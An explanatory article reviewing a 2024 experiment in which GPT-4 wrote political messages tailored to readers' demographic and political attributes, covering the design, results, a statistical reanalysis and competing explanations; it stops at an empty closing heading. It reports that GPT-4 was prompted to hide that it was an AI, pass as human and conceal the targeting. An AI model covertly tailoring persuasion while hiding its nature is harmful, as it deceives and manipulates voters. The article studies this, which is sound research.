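# Hackenburg and Margetts (2024): an experiment on political microtargeting with GPT-4

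## Why language models were expected to make political microtargeting stronger

Political microtargeting is the practice of choosing or writing a political message for a person based on data about them, such as their age, religion, party, or what they post and like on social media. Campaigns have used such techniques since the early 2000s, but for most of that time people had to write every message. Large language models such as OpenAI's GPT-4 can write the messages on request, so many researchers and technology leaders expected them to make targeted persuasion stronger. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) tested this expectation on 8,587 people in the United States. They found no statistically significant advantage for messages that GPT-4 tailored to their readers over generic messages that it wrote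 without any data about them.

Researchers in this field usually measure the persuasive effect of a message. They randomly assign people either to see the message or to join a control group that does not, then ask everyone how much they support a position. The persuasive effect is the average support among those who saw the message minus the average in the control group. If those averages are 56 percent and 50 percent, the effect is 6 percentage points.

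### When targeting can help

Targeting depends on effect heterogeneity, which means that people respond differently to the same message. If each message had the same effect on everyone, the same message would work best for every reader, and data about the reader would not help in choosing it.

Suppose that a campaign has two messages, A and B, and faces two groups of voters of equal size. The (invented) persuasive effects, in percentage points, are these:

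| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message A to everyone | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Message B to everyone | 2 | 5 | 3.5 |
| A to group 1, B to group 2 | 6 | 5 | 5.5 |

A campaign that can send only one message should send A, which gains 4 points on average. A campaign that knows who belongs to which group can send each group the message that works better for it, and gains 5.5 points on average. The benefit of targeting is the difference, 1.5 points. Comparing targeting with a random choice between A and B, which would gain 3.75 points, would overstate that benefit as 1.75 points.

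If B instead moved the two groups by 5 and 1 points, the groups would still respond very differently, since both messages would do far better in group 1. But A would be the better message in both groups, so the campaign would send A to everyone with or without the data, and targeting would gain nothing.

Heterogeneity is therefore necessary but not sufficient for targeting. In a marketing paper, *When Is Heterogeneity Actionable for Personalization?*, Shchetkina and Berman (2024) call heterogeneity "actionable" when the best message differs enough between groups for personalization to produce a real gain. In their model, the gain depends on how much people vary in their response to a given message, how much the messages differ in average effect, and how strongly a person's responses to different messages are correlated. If some voters are easier to persuade than others whatever the argument,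 that correlation is high, and the best message for one voter is usually the best for another. Shchetkina and Berman applied the model to two large field experiments, which tested 22 and 19 messages encouraging flu vaccination. Personalization beat the best single message by 4 percent in one and 18 percent in the other. In both, a weaker correlation would have increased the gain more than greater variation between people.

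The example also assumes that the campaign always knows which message suits which group. If it gets every match wrong, each group moves by only 2 points, half of what sending A to everyone would have achieved. If mistakes are equally common in both groups, the campaign has to choose the right message more than about 57 percent of the time for targeting to work better than sending A to everyone.

### The evidence before 2024

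Public worry about microtargeting owes much to Cambridge Analytica, a consulting firm that worked for the presidential campaigns of Ted Cruz and Donald Trump in the 2016 election. The firm got its data through a personality quiz app on Facebook. About 270,000 people downloaded the app, which also collected data about their friends, and Facebook later estimated that up to 87 million people were affected. Alexander Nix, the chief executive, publicly claimed that the firm had swayed voters by exploiting their individual psychological vulnerabilities. Christopher Wylie, a former employee, exposed the misuse of the data in March 2018, and the firm filed for bankruptcy that May.

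None of this shows that the messages worked. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, think the firm most likely exaggerated its claims and that its actual impact is hard to determine. Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues (2024), in *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, say the affair made microtargeting notorious, and link it to both the Brexit referendum and the US election. However, the UK's Information Commissioner found that the firm had no part in the referendum beyond some initial enquiries. Fear of microtargeting still outlasted the firm, and a British parliamentary committee concluded that relentless targeting of people's fears and prejudices was contributing to a "democratic crisis".

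Political scientists who measured persuasion directly were finding much smaller effects. In 29 weeks of the 2016 presidential campaign, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, showed samples of Americans either current campaign advertisements or an advertisement for car insurance. Over 59 experiments, they tested 49 political advertisements on 34,000 people. On average, an advertisement moved opinion of a candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. It moved voting intention by 0.7 percentage points, which they could not distinguish from zero. Coppock and his co-authors found no sign that these small averages hid large effects that cancelled out, as they would if an advertisement won over Democrats and repelled Republicans. Democrats, Republicans and independents all responded by similarly small amounts, and the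 advertisements differed little in their effects. If that holds generally, a campaign has very little to gain by matching advertisements to people.

It may not hold generally. By 2016 most Americans had firm opinions of Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton, and tailoring arguments to individuals might make more difference on a policy that people have thought less about. Hackenburg and Margetts also cite experiments in which advertisements persuaded better when they suited the viewer's personality, for instance how introverted or extroverted the viewer was, and others that found little or no effect.

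Before Hackenburg and Margetts, the most extensive test of political microtargeting was by Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*. It had two phases, in imitation of a well-run campaign. In the first, more than 23,000 people either watched one of many video advertisements or read only basic information about a policy. One set of videos was about the US Citizenship Act of 2021, an immigration bill, and the other was about a universal basic income. The researchers used the results to train a machine-learning model to predict which video would work best on which kind of person. In the second phase, they divided more than 5,000 new participants between a control group and three strategies: a video picked at random, the video that had done best overall in the first phase, and the video the model picked for that participant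 based on one to four attributes, such as age or party.

When the campaign was promoting a single policy, choosing the video by one attribute, such as party, was about 70 percent more effective than showing everyone the best single video. Using more attributes brought no further gain. David Rand, a co-author, said in MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think* that targeting had a substantial advantage, but that the team had not found much evidence for the "micro" part of it.

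The advantage also varied by issue. Targeted messages on the immigration bill were more than twice as persuasive as the best single message, according to a summary of the paper by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, so the advantage on basic income was smaller than the overall 70 percent. In a second experiment, Tappin and his co-authors let the campaign choose which issue to raise with each person. Targeting did no better than showing everyone one well-tested advertisement, though it clearly beat a campaign that neither tested nor targeted its advertisements. The same pattern appears in the two-group example if B moves the groups by 5 and 1 points. Targeting and sending A to everyone then both gain 4 points, while choosing between the messages at random gains 3.5. Much of targeting's apparent advantage over an untested, untargeted campaign comes from testing the messages.

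### From selecting messages to writing them

Tappin and his co-authors selected among existing messages, as did Harukawa (2021), who trained a model to match people with advertisements directly from data on which candidate they preferred, without relying on a psychological theory of who responds to what. A campaign that selects this way has evidence for each match, but to get it, the campaign must produce a range of messages and test them on thousands of people. It also can't send a voter anything better than the best message it already has. Rand pointed out that reliable data on political attitudes are hard to get. Unlike a shop, which quickly learns whether a customer bought the product, a campaign seldom learns whether an advertisement changed a vote.

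Writing a new message for each person means a campaign isn't limited to a fixed stock of messages. This was hardly practical before language models, because someone had to draft every version. A model can draft one in seconds from a short list of the person's attributes. In its announcement of the Hackenburg and Margetts paper, the University of Oxford said that, for example, a non-religious, liberal 28-year-old woman with a college degree might receive a very different message than a religious, conservative 61-year-old man who had only finished high school.

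The campaign gives up pretesting the new text, so how well the text fits the voter depends on what the model learned in training about how such people think. It was uncertain whether current models had learned enough. Hackenburg and Margetts cite work in which GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, reproduced the candidate preferences of some groups of Americans, but also an evaluation of nine models in which none accurately represented the political opinions of 22 demographic groups. If the model is wrong about a voter, the campaign is in the same position as one that sends group 1 the message meant for group 2.

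Simchon and colleagues gave early evidence that automated tailoring was feasible. They asked GPT-3 and ChatGPT to rewrite political advertisements from Facebook in two versions, one for people high in the personality trait of openness to experience and one for people low in it. British participants rated how persuasive they found the advertisements. Ratings of ChatGPT's versions fell slightly as the mismatch between advertisement and reader grew, but the effect for GPT-3's versions just missed statistical significance. The researchers stressed that small effects add up across an electorate, and warned of a "manipulation machine" that could find and exploit individual vulnerabilities without human input. But participants did not report whether they had changed their minds, and they may not have done so even when they rated an advertisement as persuasive.

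At a US Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator Josh Hawley asked Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, whether organizations could use language models to steer voters. Altman replied that one-on-one manipulation of voters concerned him. That August, he wrote that "personalized 1:1 persuasion", together with high-quality generated media, would be "a powerful force", as Harrison Dupré reported in *Sam Altman Fears AI's Effect on Elections*. But in November he told an audience in Toronto that nobody knew for sure how big the impact might be, according to Deschamps (2023) in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman raises concerns about AI's effect on future elections*.

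Fung and Lessig (2023), in *Here's what it might look like if A.I. is deployed*, described the danger in more detail. The two Harvard professors imagined a machine called Clogger that a campaign uses solely to win. Advertisers place a fairly small number of advertisements, but Clogger writes countless unique messages for each of millions of voters. It also learns by trial and error which messages change votes, and it holds conversations that adapt to each voter's replies. Any of these capacities might work without the others. Hackenburg and Margetts tested only tailored writing, using a single static text that each person read once.

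By the spring of 2024, the fear rested mostly on what models could plausibly do. *Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?* (2024) describes the evidence on microtargeting as mixed, but notes the concern that language models would make it both cheaper and more effective. There was little doubt that it would become cheaper. Hackenburg and Margetts set out to measure whether it would become more effective, and preregistered three questions, meaning they recorded them before collecting the data.

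Hackenburg and Margetts asked whether a model's messages are more persuasive when it has data on its readers' demographic and political attributes, and whether more attributes help more than fewer. Tappin and his co-authors had found no gain beyond the first attribute, but their program picked from a fixed set of videos, which limited how much detail it could use. A program that writes new messages might be able to use more. Hackenburg and Margetts also asked whether some attributes, such as party or religion, make a tailored message more persuasive than others do.

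## How the experiment worked

Hackenburg and Margetts recruited participants through Prolific, a website where people take part in surveys and experiments for pay. All participants lived in the United States, spoke English as a first language and were over 18. About as many women as men took part.

Participants first reported seven demographic attributes (age, ethnicity, gender, education, religious affiliation, occupation and geographic location) and three political ones (party, ideology and political engagement). They typed in their occupation and location and chose the other answers from lists. They also answered an attention check, and the researchers excluded anyone who failed.

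A web application built for the study then assigned the participant at random to one of four conditions. In three of them, it prompted GPT-4 to write an argument of around 200 words and showed it to the participant. The control group read no message. Everyone then answered five questions measuring support for a position on one issue.

People who had read a message were also asked who they thought had written it and whom it would persuade. They answered the second question on a scale from someone very different from themselves to someone very similar, with similarity defined as sharing political and demographic attributes. The researchers wanted to know whether readers of tailored messages would notice that the text suited people like them.

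Because the five questions came only after the message, the experiment can show how the groups differed on average, but not how much any one person's opinion changed. It also measured opinions only moments after people read the message. In an interview with her institute, *Does political microtargeting with large language models offer persuasive returns?* (2024), Margetts noted that participants were focused on the message, while political advertisements online must compete for attention.

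### The attributes and the issues

Hackenburg and Margetts picked attributes that earlier microtargeting research had used and that appear in real voter databases. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), they defended this choice against two critics who favored richer psychological data. They argued that party, race, age and gender strongly shape political attitudes, and that campaigns can obtain such data, unlike measures of personality. In the interview, Hackenburg said that most reasonably well-funded campaigns hold many of the attributes tested, along with records of voting and donations. Consultancies and technology companies may add estimates of personality, views on specific issues and browsing history. The experiment used none of these, but its data were probably more accurate than a campaign's because participants had supplied them minutes earlier.

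The messages covered four issues: digital privacy, sanctions on China, support for NATO and renewable energy. GPT-4 argued for a fixed position on each one, which the researchers call an issue stance. For instance, it argued against strengthening digital privacy rights. The application picked the issue at random, so some participants read arguments for a view they already held.

If nearly everyone already agrees with a stance, a message can't raise support much, even if it is tailored. Hackenburg's next experiment, *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024), guarded against this problem. It used ten stances from earlier research, which had shown that people could be persuaded on them. Neither Democrats nor Republicans were already close to full support or full opposition on any of the ten.

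### Four conditions of very different sizes

The application divided participants unequally among the groups. The sizes below are estimates based on the assignment probabilities and the final sample of 8,587, assuming participants were spread evenly over the four issues.

| Condition | Message | Probability | People | People per issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | None | 0.10 | 860 | 215 |
| Generic message | Written with no data about the reader | 0.16 | 1,370 | 340 |
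| False targeting | Tailored to attributes the reader did not have | 0.10 | 860 | 215 |
| Accurate targeting | Tailored to the reader's real attributes | 0.64 | 5,500 | 1,370 |

The application divided the accurate targeting group into five equal subgroups, whose messages drew on 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 attributes chosen at random from the ten. Each subgroup had about 1,100 people, or 275 per issue. Accurate targeting took up so much of the sample because the researchers needed enough people at each level to test whether more data made messages more persuasive. In the false targeting condition, GPT-4 also received between one and nine attributes, all of them wrong.

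The unequal group sizes made the comparison between accurate targeting and the generic message less precise, because precision depends mostly on the smaller group and only about 340 people per issue read a generic message. If answers had a standard deviation of 20 points on a 100-point scale (an illustrative figure), the difference between the two conditions would have a margin of error of about 2.4 points on each issue. Splitting the same people equally between the conditions would have reduced the margin to about 1.9 points. Targeting gained 1.5 points in the two-group example of the previous section, and an experiment with a 2.4-point margin would usually fail to detect a gain of that size on a single issue. Averaging over the four issues improves the precision, though less so if the effect of tailoring differs from issue to issue.

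In the generic condition, which Hackenburg and Margetts call "best message", the message was whatever GPT-4 wrote when asked for a persuasive argument. The researchers did not test several messages and choose the best. In the earlier experiment by Tappin and his co-authors, the best single message was a video that had already outperformed other videos in tests with thousands of viewers. Hackenburg and Margetts left GPT-4's temperature, a setting that controls how much its output varies, at the default of 1.0, so the same prompt could produce different messages.

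### Two prompts that differed in more than data

GPT-4 received a system message, which set out its role and rules, and a prompt with the specific task. In every condition, the system message cast the model as a political persuasion expert and instructed it to choose the most persuasive arguments, tone and style, to hide that it was an AI, and to try to pass as human.

In the prompts for the two targeting conditions, Hackenburg and Margetts added that the expert was "specializing in microtargeting techniques" and should use the attributes provided to shape the message. They also told the model not to mention those attributes directly or make the tailoring obvious. They then listed the attributes of a "person X" and asked for an argument that would persuade that person. In the generic prompt, they asked for an argument that would persuade "a person".

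The researchers kept the targeting secret because they expected covert messages to show the largest effects. Voters tend to disapprove of microtargeting, and people rate a message lower when they realize that it targets them or that an AI wrote it. Real campaigns have often hidden their targeting too. But secrecy also limited how the model could use the data. It could choose an argument about jobs for a factory worker, for example, but it could not openly address the reader as one.

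Accurate targeting therefore differs from the generic condition both in giving the model data about the reader and in giving it different instructions. The different instructions could hide a benefit from the data by making the writing worse, or create the appearance of one by making it better. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, avoided most of this problem in two experiments on charity appeals. They gave GPT-4.5, a later OpenAI model, the same instructions for generic and tailored posts, except that those for tailored posts also described the audience and told the model to write for it.

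Accurate targeting can also be compared with false targeting, which used the same instructions but false attributes for the reader. Hackenburg and Margetts included this condition largely as a robustness check, to see whether any effect of tailoring came from a real match with the reader. But a message written for somebody else may put readers off, which would make accurate targeting look good by comparison even if it did no better than an untailored message.

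Caffier and colleagues found signs that this happens. They also showed people appeals written for an audience unlike them. For example, an older, religious, right-leaning man might see a post written for young, secular, left-leaning women. In two experiments with about 650 participants each, people rated the model's mismatched posts as less persuasive than its generic ones. In the second, mismatched posts averaged 4.55 on a seven-point scale and generic posts 4.94. Donations in that experiment, which also included posts written by people, gave weaker support, as mismatched appeals attracted 11.0 percent of participants' bonus money and generic appeals 11.1 percent. The mismatch was also more extreme than in many of the false targeting messages, which might get only one attribute wrong.

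An invented example shows how both comparisons can mislead. Suppose that the generic message moves opinion by 8 points, and that the targeting instructions without any data would produce a slightly worse message, worth 7 points. Correct attributes add 1 point and incorrect ones subtract 2:

| | Persuasive effect |
|---|---|
| Generic message | 8 |
| Targeting instructions, no data | 7 |
| Accurate targeting | 8 |
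| False targeting | 5 |

The data add 1 point, but comparing accurate targeting with the generic message gives 0, and comparing it with false targeting gives 3. The experiment lacked the condition in the second row, which would have separated the effect of the data from the effect of the instructions.

### From answers to estimates

To estimate the effects, Hackenburg and Margetts used linear regression, separately for each issue. Their first model can be written as:

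support = a + b₁ × accurate + b₂ × false + b₃ × control + covariates + error

Each of the three named variables equals 1 for people in that condition and 0 for everyone else. People who read a generic message have 0 on all three, so the model compares every other condition with theirs. The coefficient b₁ is the average difference in support between accurate targeting and the generic message, which answers the main research question. The persuasive effect of the generic message is −b₃, and the effect of accurate targeting is b₁ − b₃. To get an overall figure, the researchers averaged the estimates for the four issues, giving more weight to the more precise ones.

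The researchers departed from their preregistered plan by adding party, ideology and political knowledge, all measured before the message, as covariates in every model. People's politics explain part of the variation in their answers, so adjusting for these covariates makes the estimates slightly more precise. Hackenburg and Margetts report that this did not change the overall results.

The study used two statistical models to test whether support increased with the number of attributes. The first estimated the average change in support for each additional attribute, as if every attribute added the same amount. The second estimated a separate effect for each of the five subgroups, which allowed for an uneven pattern, such as a gain that levels off after three attributes.

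The researchers departed from their plan again in the second of these models. They had intended to include the generic message as targeting with zero attributes, but they removed it because its prompt was slightly different. They report that the results hold either way. Their reason for removing it applies equally to the main comparison, which has the same difference in prompts.

To find out whether some attributes work better than others, the researchers used a final model with one variable for each of the ten attributes, showing whether GPT-4 had received it. They then tested whether all ten had the same effect. The description of this model lists income, while the list of attributes collected has occupation instead. To produce the published estimates for each attribute, they fitted the model with one attribute at a time.

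The estimates for individual attributes draw on many of the same messages. Prompts with many attributes are more likely to include any particular one, so a prompt that included age contained 6.6 attributes on average. The estimate for age therefore reflects messages that also drew on five or six other facts about the reader. Only about 110 people read a message tailored to age alone. A modest advantage for one attribute would be hard to detect in these data.

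### Who took part, and who left

The final sample leaned liberal and Democratic, which Hackenburg and Margetts list as a limitation because people's existing politics may affect how they respond to persuasion. The lean could have raised or lowered the measured benefit of targeting, and it is hard to say which without knowing whom GPT-4's generic messages suited best. In the earlier two-group example, message A suits group 1 and message B suits group 2. If group 1 made up three-quarters of the electorate instead of half, the advantage of targeting over sending A to everyone would fall from 1.5 points to 0.75. But if the generic message resembled B, which suits the minority, targeting would gain 3 points.

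Some people also left before finishing. The application did not record incomplete responses, but according to Prolific's records, about 412 people, roughly 4 percent, stayed for at least ten seconds and left without answering the questions on the issue. Some of them must have left before seeing any message. These departures could bias the results if they depended on the condition, for example if people who disliked a tailored message quit more often than those who disliked a generic one. The researchers found no sign that departures had made the groups demographically different, and they used a sensitivity analysis to rule out uneven departures as the explanation for their results.

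### The model and the data

GPT-4 wrote all the messages in July 2023, when it was the strongest model available to the public. Some researchers reported that it got worse at certain tasks around that time. Others disputed this, and OpenAI denied changing the model, but Hackenburg and Margetts could not rule out that it had changed during the experiment.

Their article identifies the model as GPT-4 without giving a version number. One likely candidate is the version OpenAI released in June 2023. In its *Deprecation notice*, OpenAI scheduled that version to shut down on October 23, 2026, so other researchers may no longer be able to repeat the experiment with the same model.

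Hackenburg and Margetts published their data so that others can reanalyze the results, including a dataset called GPTarget2024 with information on thousands of the tailored messages. They share the application's code case by case with researchers who want to study personalized persuasion, because a campaign could have used the application to do what the experiment simulated.

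## What the experiment found and how the authors explain it

GPT-4's generic messages raised support for the stances they argued for by an average of 6.20 percentage points over the control group. Messages tailored to the reader's real attributes raised it by 4.83 points. That overall difference was not statistically significant, but Hackenburg and Margetts found that the results varied widely between issues. The persuasive effects below are in percentage points:

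| Issue | Accurate targeting | Generic message | False targeting | P, accurate vs generic | P, accurate vs false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 6.37 | 8.03 | 0.171 | 0.997 |
| China sanctions | 7.29 | 11.94 | 4.21 | < 0.001 | 0.082 |
| NATO support | 5.62 | 8.37 | 0.96 | < 0.042 | < 0.001 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 1.07 | 0.14 | 0.547 | 0.818 |
| All issues | 4.83 | 6.20 | 3.12 | 0.226 | 0.152 |

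A P-value is the probability of finding a gap at least as large as the one observed if the conditions did not actually differ. Researchers usually call a gap statistically significant if P is below 0.05. Across all issues, generic messages also did significantly better than falsely targeted ones (P = 0.016).

Tailored messages never significantly beat generic ones. They were 1.65 points ahead on digital privacy, but chance could easily produce a gap that size. Generic messages did significantly better on China sanctions, by 4.65 points, and on NATO, by 2.75. Of these two results, only the one on China would remain significant after a strict correction for the table's eight single-issue comparisons, which would require a P-value below about 0.006.

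The results for renewable energy are little evidence either way. Support was already extremely high, so no message could raise it much, and the researchers could not distinguish the effect of any of the three kinds of message from zero. Including this issue also shrinks the overall gap between generic and tailored messages. Across the other three issues, the simple average effect is 8.9 points for generic messages and 7.0 for tailored ones.

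By contrast, Hackenburg and Margetts report that a single message on digital privacy increased support for the stance against stronger privacy rights by nearly 50 percent. The gain was about 8 points, so support in the control group was probably only around 16 on a 100-point scale.

On NATO, messages tailored to real attributes did 4.66 points better than messages tailored to false ones. GPT-4 had the same instructions in both conditions, so the data must have changed the messages in ways that mattered to readers. But generic messages did better than either, and 7.41 points better than the falsely targeted ones. The gap therefore looks more like harm from mismatched targeting than a benefit from accurate targeting. Caffier and colleagues suggest that such harm may occur because readers who sense that a message is meant for someone else find it less relevant than a neutral appeal. On digital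 privacy, however, false attributes worked exactly as well as real ones.

### More data, different readers and what they noticed

GPT-4's messages did not become significantly more persuasive when it was given more data about readers. On average, each additional attribute added 0.13 points (P = 0.20), or about 1 point between one attribute and nine. The estimates per attribute were positive for digital privacy (0.35 points), China sanctions (0.37) and renewable energy (0.06) and negative for NATO (−0.27), but none differed significantly from zero. Messages based on nine attributes also did not do significantly better than those based on one (P = 0.805). A useful gain is still possible, because the average slope and its P-value are compatible with anything from a loss of about 0.5 points to a gain of about 2.6 between one attribute and nine.

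The choice of attributes given to GPT-4 also made no detectable difference. Hackenburg and Margetts could not reject the hypothesis that all ten worked equally well, either overall (P = 0.689) or on any single issue. They did not test whether combining attributes, such as age and gender, helps more than the sum of their separate effects.

The researchers then checked whether tailored messages worked better on some groups of readers than others. They found no significant differences by gender, education, party, political engagement or religion, but tailored messages persuaded people aged 46 or over more than younger people. This doesn't show that tailored messages persuade older people more than generic ones do, since older people may be easier to persuade with either. One significant result among six traits could also be due to chance.

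Readers barely noticed the tailoring. When asked whom the message would persuade, readers of accurately targeted messages were 4.3 percentage points more likely than readers of generic messages (P = 0.001), and 4.4 points more likely than readers of falsely targeted messages (P = 0.009), to choose someone "somewhat similar" to themselves. Readers of falsely targeted messages were 2.8 points more likely than readers of accurately targeted ones to say "very different" (P = 0.001). GPT-4 had evidently used the attributes, but most people thought that messages of every kind would persuade both people like them and people unlike them.

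Readers of accurately targeted messages were also 3 percentage points more likely than readers of generic messages to name an AI as the author (P = 0.012). This can't explain much of the gap in persuasion, because even if all of those additional readers had ignored the message, the average effect would have fallen by only about 0.2 points.

### What the null result rules out

In the published results, tailored messages did 1.37 points worse overall than generic ones, with a P-value of 0.226. An estimate with that P-value lies about 1.2 standard errors from zero, so the standard error (the typical size of the chance error in the estimate) must be about 1.1 points. The 95 percent confidence interval therefore runs from roughly −3.6 to +0.9, which means the experiment could have missed a benefit from tailoring of up to about 0.9 points.

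A large average gain on these issues is therefore unlikely. In the video experiment by Tappin and his co-authors, targeting by one attribute was about 70 percent more effective than the best single message. A 70 percent advantage over GPT-4's generic messages would be 4.3 points, far outside the interval. A gain of half a point is well inside it and might matter to a campaign in a close election. On digital privacy alone, the same calculation gives a range from −0.7 to +4.0, so a substantial benefit remains possible there.

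The standard error of 1.1 is puzzlingly large. The P-values for each issue imply standard errors of roughly 1.1 to 1.4, and combining four separate estimates with errors of that size should reduce the standard error to about 0.6. The interval would then run from about −2.6 to just below zero, and tailored messages would be significantly worse than generic ones on these four issues taken together.

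Hackenburg and Margetts describe the overall figures only as precision-weighted means, which does not explain the discrepancy. They may have compared the two average effects as if their errors were independent. Both effects are measured against the same control group, so chance differences in who joined that group shift both equally and should cancel out when one is subtracted from the other. With the estimated group sizes, treating the errors as independent gives P-values of about 0.23, 0.16 and 0.02 for the three overall comparisons, close to the published 0.226, 0.152 and 0.016. This explanation is inferred from rounded numbers, and the replication code could confirm or refute it.

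We can't infer much about other issues from either interval, because the experiment tested only four issues and the gap ranged from 1.65 points in favor of tailoring to 4.65 points against it. If the four were a random sample of all the issues a campaign might raise, the interval for the average issue would run from about −5.9 to +2.7 points.

A small or noisy experiment will often produce no significant difference even when a real one exists, so "not significantly different" does not mean "equal". To show that two kinds of message are practically equal, researchers have to choose a negligible margin of difference in advance, then show that the whole interval lies within it. If the margin were 1 point in either direction, the interval from −3.6 to +0.9 would fail the test because tailored messages could be more than 3 points worse, but it would support the narrower conclusion that they are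 not more than 1 point better.

### The best argument may be the same for everyone

Hackenburg and Margetts offer three possible explanations for their findings. One is that political microtargeting, at least in this form, is ineffective. The most persuasive argument for a stance may depend on what is broadly compelling about the issue and little on who is reading. In the two-group example from the first section, this is the case where message A works best for both groups.

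The results on attributes fit this explanation, under which it would matter little how many attributes GPT-4 was given, or which ones. The strength of the generic messages also fits. Summerfield and colleagues report that messages by the older model GPT-3 increased support for a smoking ban or stricter gun control by about 2 to 4 percent, so GPT-4's generic average of 6.20 points was a high baseline for targeted messages to exceed.

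But if attributes were merely irrelevant, tailored and generic messages should have been equally persuasive, and on China sanctions they clearly weren't. Tailoring must have made the messages less persuasive there. In a 200-word message, an argument chosen to suit the reader may replace a stronger one that would have worked on almost anyone. The different instructions in the targeting prompt could also have made the writing worse. The NATO result also shows that the fit between message and reader can matter a good deal, even if it mattered mainly when GPT-4 had the wrong data.

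### GPT-4 may misjudge what groups believe

Another explanation is that good tailoring would work, but GPT-4 doesn't understand its audience well enough to do it. Hackenburg and Margetts rely on an evaluation of nine models by Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* The researchers put 1,498 Pew Research Center poll questions to models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, and compared the probability that a model gave to each answer with the share of Americans who chose it. On 500 contentious questions, they also told the models to answer as a member of one of 22 groups, such as Republicans or Jewish people. This brought most models somewhat closer to the group's real opinions, but they still represented some groups better than others.

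GPT-4 was not among the nine models, and Santurkar and colleagues caution that results from multiple-choice questions may not carry over to open-ended writing. Their study makes it plausible that GPT-4 misjudged its readers but cannot show that it did.

The experiment gives mixed evidence on whether GPT-4 lacked useful knowledge about the groups. If it did, messages tailored to people's real attributes should have worked no better than messages tailored to false ones. This was true on digital privacy but not on NATO. The age result also fits poorly with a lack of knowledge. Santurkar and colleagues found that all nine models poorly reflected the opinions of people aged 65 and over, which would suggest that tailored messages should work worst on older readers. In the experiment, the messages worked better on people aged 46 and over than on younger people.

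Models much newer than GPT-4 can usually predict which way a group leans. Imam (2026), in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, gave Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 the national results of opinion surveys and asked them to predict how particular groups had answered. They got the direction of a group's difference from the national figure right about 79 to 83 percent of the time, with half credit when they simply repeated that figure. A simple statistical model scored 77 percent. Imam runs a company that sells a competing model, so he had no commercial reason to overstate Claude's accuracy. But a campaign also needs to know why people hold their views, because two people can oppose sanctions on China for different reasons, and the argument that persuades one may not persuade the other.

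Models also have trouble using several attributes at once. Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026), in *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, asked eight models to predict how groups such as Black Republicans would answer Pew's questions. They first recorded each model's errors when it was given only the person's race or only their party. A model that used both facts should combine both errors, but in 75 to 82 percent of cases the errors looked more like those for a single attribute. Given three attributes, the models behaved as if they had at most two in at least 90 percent of cases. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 were no better at this than older models, although GPT-5.5 made smaller errors overall.

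In real survey data, by contrast, the influences of different attributes roughly add up, and groups become more distinctive as attributes combine. The models were especially likely to neglect race and religion, which had the strongest influence on real opinions.

This suggests another possible explanation for why giving GPT-4 more attributes did not make its messages more persuasive. If GPT-4 also relied on only one or two of the attributes it was given, nine would have helped it little more than one. In that case, knowing more about the reader might help a writer who could use the information. However, Rennard and Xypolopoulos tested predictions of survey answers, and a model that ignores an attribute when predicting answers might still use it when writing an argument.

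Hackenburg and Margetts call for research on whether models are better at persuading the groups whose opinions they represent more accurately. Such research would test much more directly whether the result arose because GPT-4 represented its readers inaccurately. If accuracy made no difference to persuasion, that would be a poor explanation.

### Tailored messages may rely on stereotypes

GPT-4 might also capture a group's typical opinion but miss the variation among its members. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers people prefer, could cause this. Santurkar and colleagues found that OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which was trained this way, usually put more than 99 percent of its probability on a single answer. On contentious topics, its answers tended toward the most common view among liberals and moderates and did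 not reflect the disagreement within those groups. A message written for an imaginary average Democrat could seem stereotyped or contradictory to a real one.

Other research supports part of this account. *Large language models that replace human participants* (2024) compares four models with 3,200 people across 16 demographic identities, and presents evidence that the models both misportray groups and flatten the differences within them. In *Who Gets Which Message?*, Islam (2026) had GPT-4o and two other models write climate messages for readers of a given age and gender. Messages for men and young people were more assertive, while those for women and older people more often featured warmth, care and tradition. Islam analyzed only the wording, including verbs, expressions of certainty and commands, and did not test whether the stereotyped messages were less persuasive.

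The evidence on flattening is mixed. Rennard and Xypolopoulos found that their models predicted more disagreement within groups than existed, which they call "a hedge, not a caricature". The collapse toward one answer in text-davinci-003 may therefore be weak evidence about other models, including GPT-4.

Stereotyping would help to explain why tailored messages did worse than generic ones on China and NATO, since an irritating message can be worse than an impersonal one. But readers were slightly more likely to say that a tailored message would suit someone similar to them, and if many had felt caricatured, they might have said that it would suit someone different. This is weak evidence against the explanation, because people can recognize that a message is aimed at their group and still dislike it. Asking readers whether the messages seemed stereotyped would have been a more direct test.

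### How the authors presented the result

In the University of Oxford's *Effectiveness of large language models in political microtargeting assessed in new study*, Hackenburg narrowed the explanations to two. Either text-based microtargeting is not a very effective strategy, or GPT-4 cannot do it well when used as it was in the experiment. A better model or prompt could help if the problem is GPT-4, but it would not help much if the same arguments work best on everyone. The experiment cannot show which explanation is right, and both may be partly true.

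Hackenburg and Margetts had tested one model with one approach to prompting, and thought that stronger models or other methods might show a benefit. They therefore described their findings as "a lower bound for the microtargeting capacities of LLMs". This is a prediction about progress rather than a statistical bound, since another prompt or set of issues could also produce a worse result. In a later reply to two critics, they agreed that the messages had been only marginally personalized, but denied having concluded that personalization does not work. They said they had shown only that microtargeting with current models was not guaranteed to make messages more persuasive.

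In the university's announcement, Margetts said that the leaders of big technology firms had made "grand claims" about microtargeting by language models, and that the research had "gone some way towards challenging such claims". It does challenge the idea that a model becomes much more persuasive as soon as it has a voter's details. Sam Altman's warnings, however, were about one-on-one persuasion, which could include long conversations. Hackenburg said in the Hackenburg and Margetts interview that tailoring might well help more in a conversation, where a model has more room to use information about a person.

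## Whether richer data, conversation or newer models change the result

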